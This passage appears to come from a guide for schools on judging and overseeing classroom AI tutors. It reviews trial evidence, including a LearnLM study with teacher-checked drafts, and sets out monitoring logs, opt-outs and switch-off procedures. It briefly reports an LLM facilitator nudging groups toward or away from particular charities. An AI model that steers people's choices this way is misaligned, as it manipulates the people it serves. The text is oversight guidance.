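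Students' work with the tutor can also give a false impression of how much they learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students in which those using ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without AI. Students using a version instructed to act as a tutor differed from the control group by only 0.01 standard deviations on the exam. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long study in which adding human tutors to AI tutoring improved students' work in the program but had no significant effect on state test scores overall, though weaker students' scores rose.

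There is less evidence about tutors working with groups. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis that now covers 37 studies of AI in maths learning, found larger effects in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than in individual ones. But this combines three settings, so group work may not explain the advantage. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) studied human tutors with up to ten learners each. When the tutors received automated feedback, learners explained their reasoning more, but talk was no more evenly balanced. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the AI moved groups towards or away from particular charities without significantly changing how far members agreed, and participants still preferred having it. So a school shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to judge how the tutor affects a discussion.

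### What the LearnLM trial measured

The LearnLM trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, used a different design. The team assigned 91 of the 165 students to receive prewritten hints after a mistake and 74 to be tutored by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor alone and LearnLM with a human tutor checking its messages. The same student could get both kinds of tutoring, so differences between students had less effect on the comparison. The chats looked identical, so students couldn't tell which kind they were getting.

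| Result after a mistake | Hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the next unit's first question right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better test of learning because students answered a question on a new topic without help. The LearnLM team estimates a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better than a human tutor alone. That is encouraging, but it is still possible that supervised LearnLM had no benefit over a human tutor.

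The comparison with hints is less reliable than the percentages make it look. The thousands of answers came from only 165 students. The team adjusted for students' earlier performance but described no adjustment for similarities within a class. They also counted a cancelled tutoring session as a hint, which would have made hints look worse if the students who cancelled were less motivated.

The team found factual errors in only five of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts and harmful content in none. But the supervisors changed about one draft in four, often to adjust the pace. Because the trial tested the AI and an experienced teacher working together, it can't show how patient students would have been without those changes.

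The team also simulated how many students a tutor can handle at once. Six tutors worked while six others played students, and a new session began every minute until the tutor asked for help or left someone waiting for more than a minute. Tutors managed an average of 3.5 sessions at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without them, but each session took longer with the drafts, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The team therefore estimates that a tutor could complete 41 sessions an hour with the drafts instead of 35, an increase of only 16%. The simulation didn't measure how well anyone taught at full capacity, and real students may be harder to handle than colleagues playing them.

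The trial provides evidence that AI drafts can support good private tutoring when a teacher checks them. It can't show how a group message affects students at different levels, or whether helping Dan reduces what Ben learns. LearnLM's instructions contained nothing from earlier sessions, so the trial also couldn't test whether a tutor that keeps notes on the whole class reveals them to the wrong student. And because students switched between the two kinds of tutoring, the trial can't show how a term of either kind would affect them.

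### Checks while the tutor is in use

A trial result can become outdated quickly. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so students used the new model for the last three. Harrison and colleagues call AI tutoring a "moving intervention" and recommend repeating small randomised trials as the product changes. They also recommend recording the software version and how teachers used it, since one class may use the same version for homework and another may use it during lessons.

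A school can build such a comparison into its rollout by drawing lots for which classes start this term and which start next term. Several schools should combine their results. Meanwhile, the log should record counts and times, so that staff don't need to open private chats for routine checks. The limits below are suggestions:

| What to log | When to review it | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
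| Model version, settings and every change to them | Before each change takes effect | The new version fails the tests with simulated groups |
| Help per student, as in the attention audit, and unanswered questions | Every week | A student gets less than half of their intended share for two weeks |
| Private facts that the message check blocked or that a person reported | Every school day | Any fact reaches the wrong person |
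| Safety alerts and the time until someone read them | Every school day | An alert arrives late or goes to the wrong person |
| Teacher time | One week each half-term | The tutor takes more of the teacher's time than it saves |
| Test results for the whole class and its lowest quarter | Every term | Either does clearly worse than in classes still waiting for the tutor |
| Cancelled sessions and objections | Every month | One group of students cancels or objects much more than others |

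Sharing a device makes some of these checks harder. In *Teaching with Gemini*, students worked in pairs and different pairs used the same tablets, so the researchers couldn't link chats to individual test results. The tutor's software should therefore record who is taking part in each session, even when only one person types.

Frequent reviews also produce false alarms. If a school checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The school can reasonably wait for a second bad result before acting on noisy measures such as weekly shares of help, but it should act on the first leak or missed alert.

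Students need an easy way to refuse help. On Eedi, they could cancel a tutoring session at any time and get a prewritten hint instead. A school can offer the same choice and add a button that sends a disputed decision to the teacher. If Ben thinks the tutor has misjudged what he can do, the teacher should look at his work and reply within a week. He should also be able to object on paper or in person, since he may not want to complain about the tutor through the tutor.

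Parents should have the name of someone at the school who can explain the tutor's decisions, correct its notes or stop their child's private chats. A child who stops using the tutor needs equivalent help from the teacher, and can still take part in the table's discussion without the tutor reading or storing their messages. If the family allows it, the child's test score should stay in the class's results, because leaving out students who quit after doing badly with the tutor would make it look more effective than it was.

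If the tutor makes a mistake with safety alerts or private notes that would have stopped the launch, that is also a reason to switch the whole tutor off immediately. If the problem is limited to the group channel, such as messages that repeatedly embarrass Chloe, switching off that channel may be enough. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the tutor should stay off until the new version passes the tests or the school gets the old one back.

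Poor learning results need more care, because one disappointing test may be due to chance. If the lowest quarter of students does clearly worse at the end of term than the lowest quarter in the waiting classes, the school should stop using the tutor for those students, even if the class average has risen. The school can then test a replacement design in another small trial. One instructor in the study by Li and colleagues never gave students the planned AI agents because the agents' answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. Schools should be just as willing to stop using a tutor they have already paid for.

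Every teacher who uses the tutor should know how to switch it off without calling the supplier, and should practise doing so before the first lesson. While it is off, students need another source of hints, and someone still has to read the safety alerts that arrived before it was switched off.
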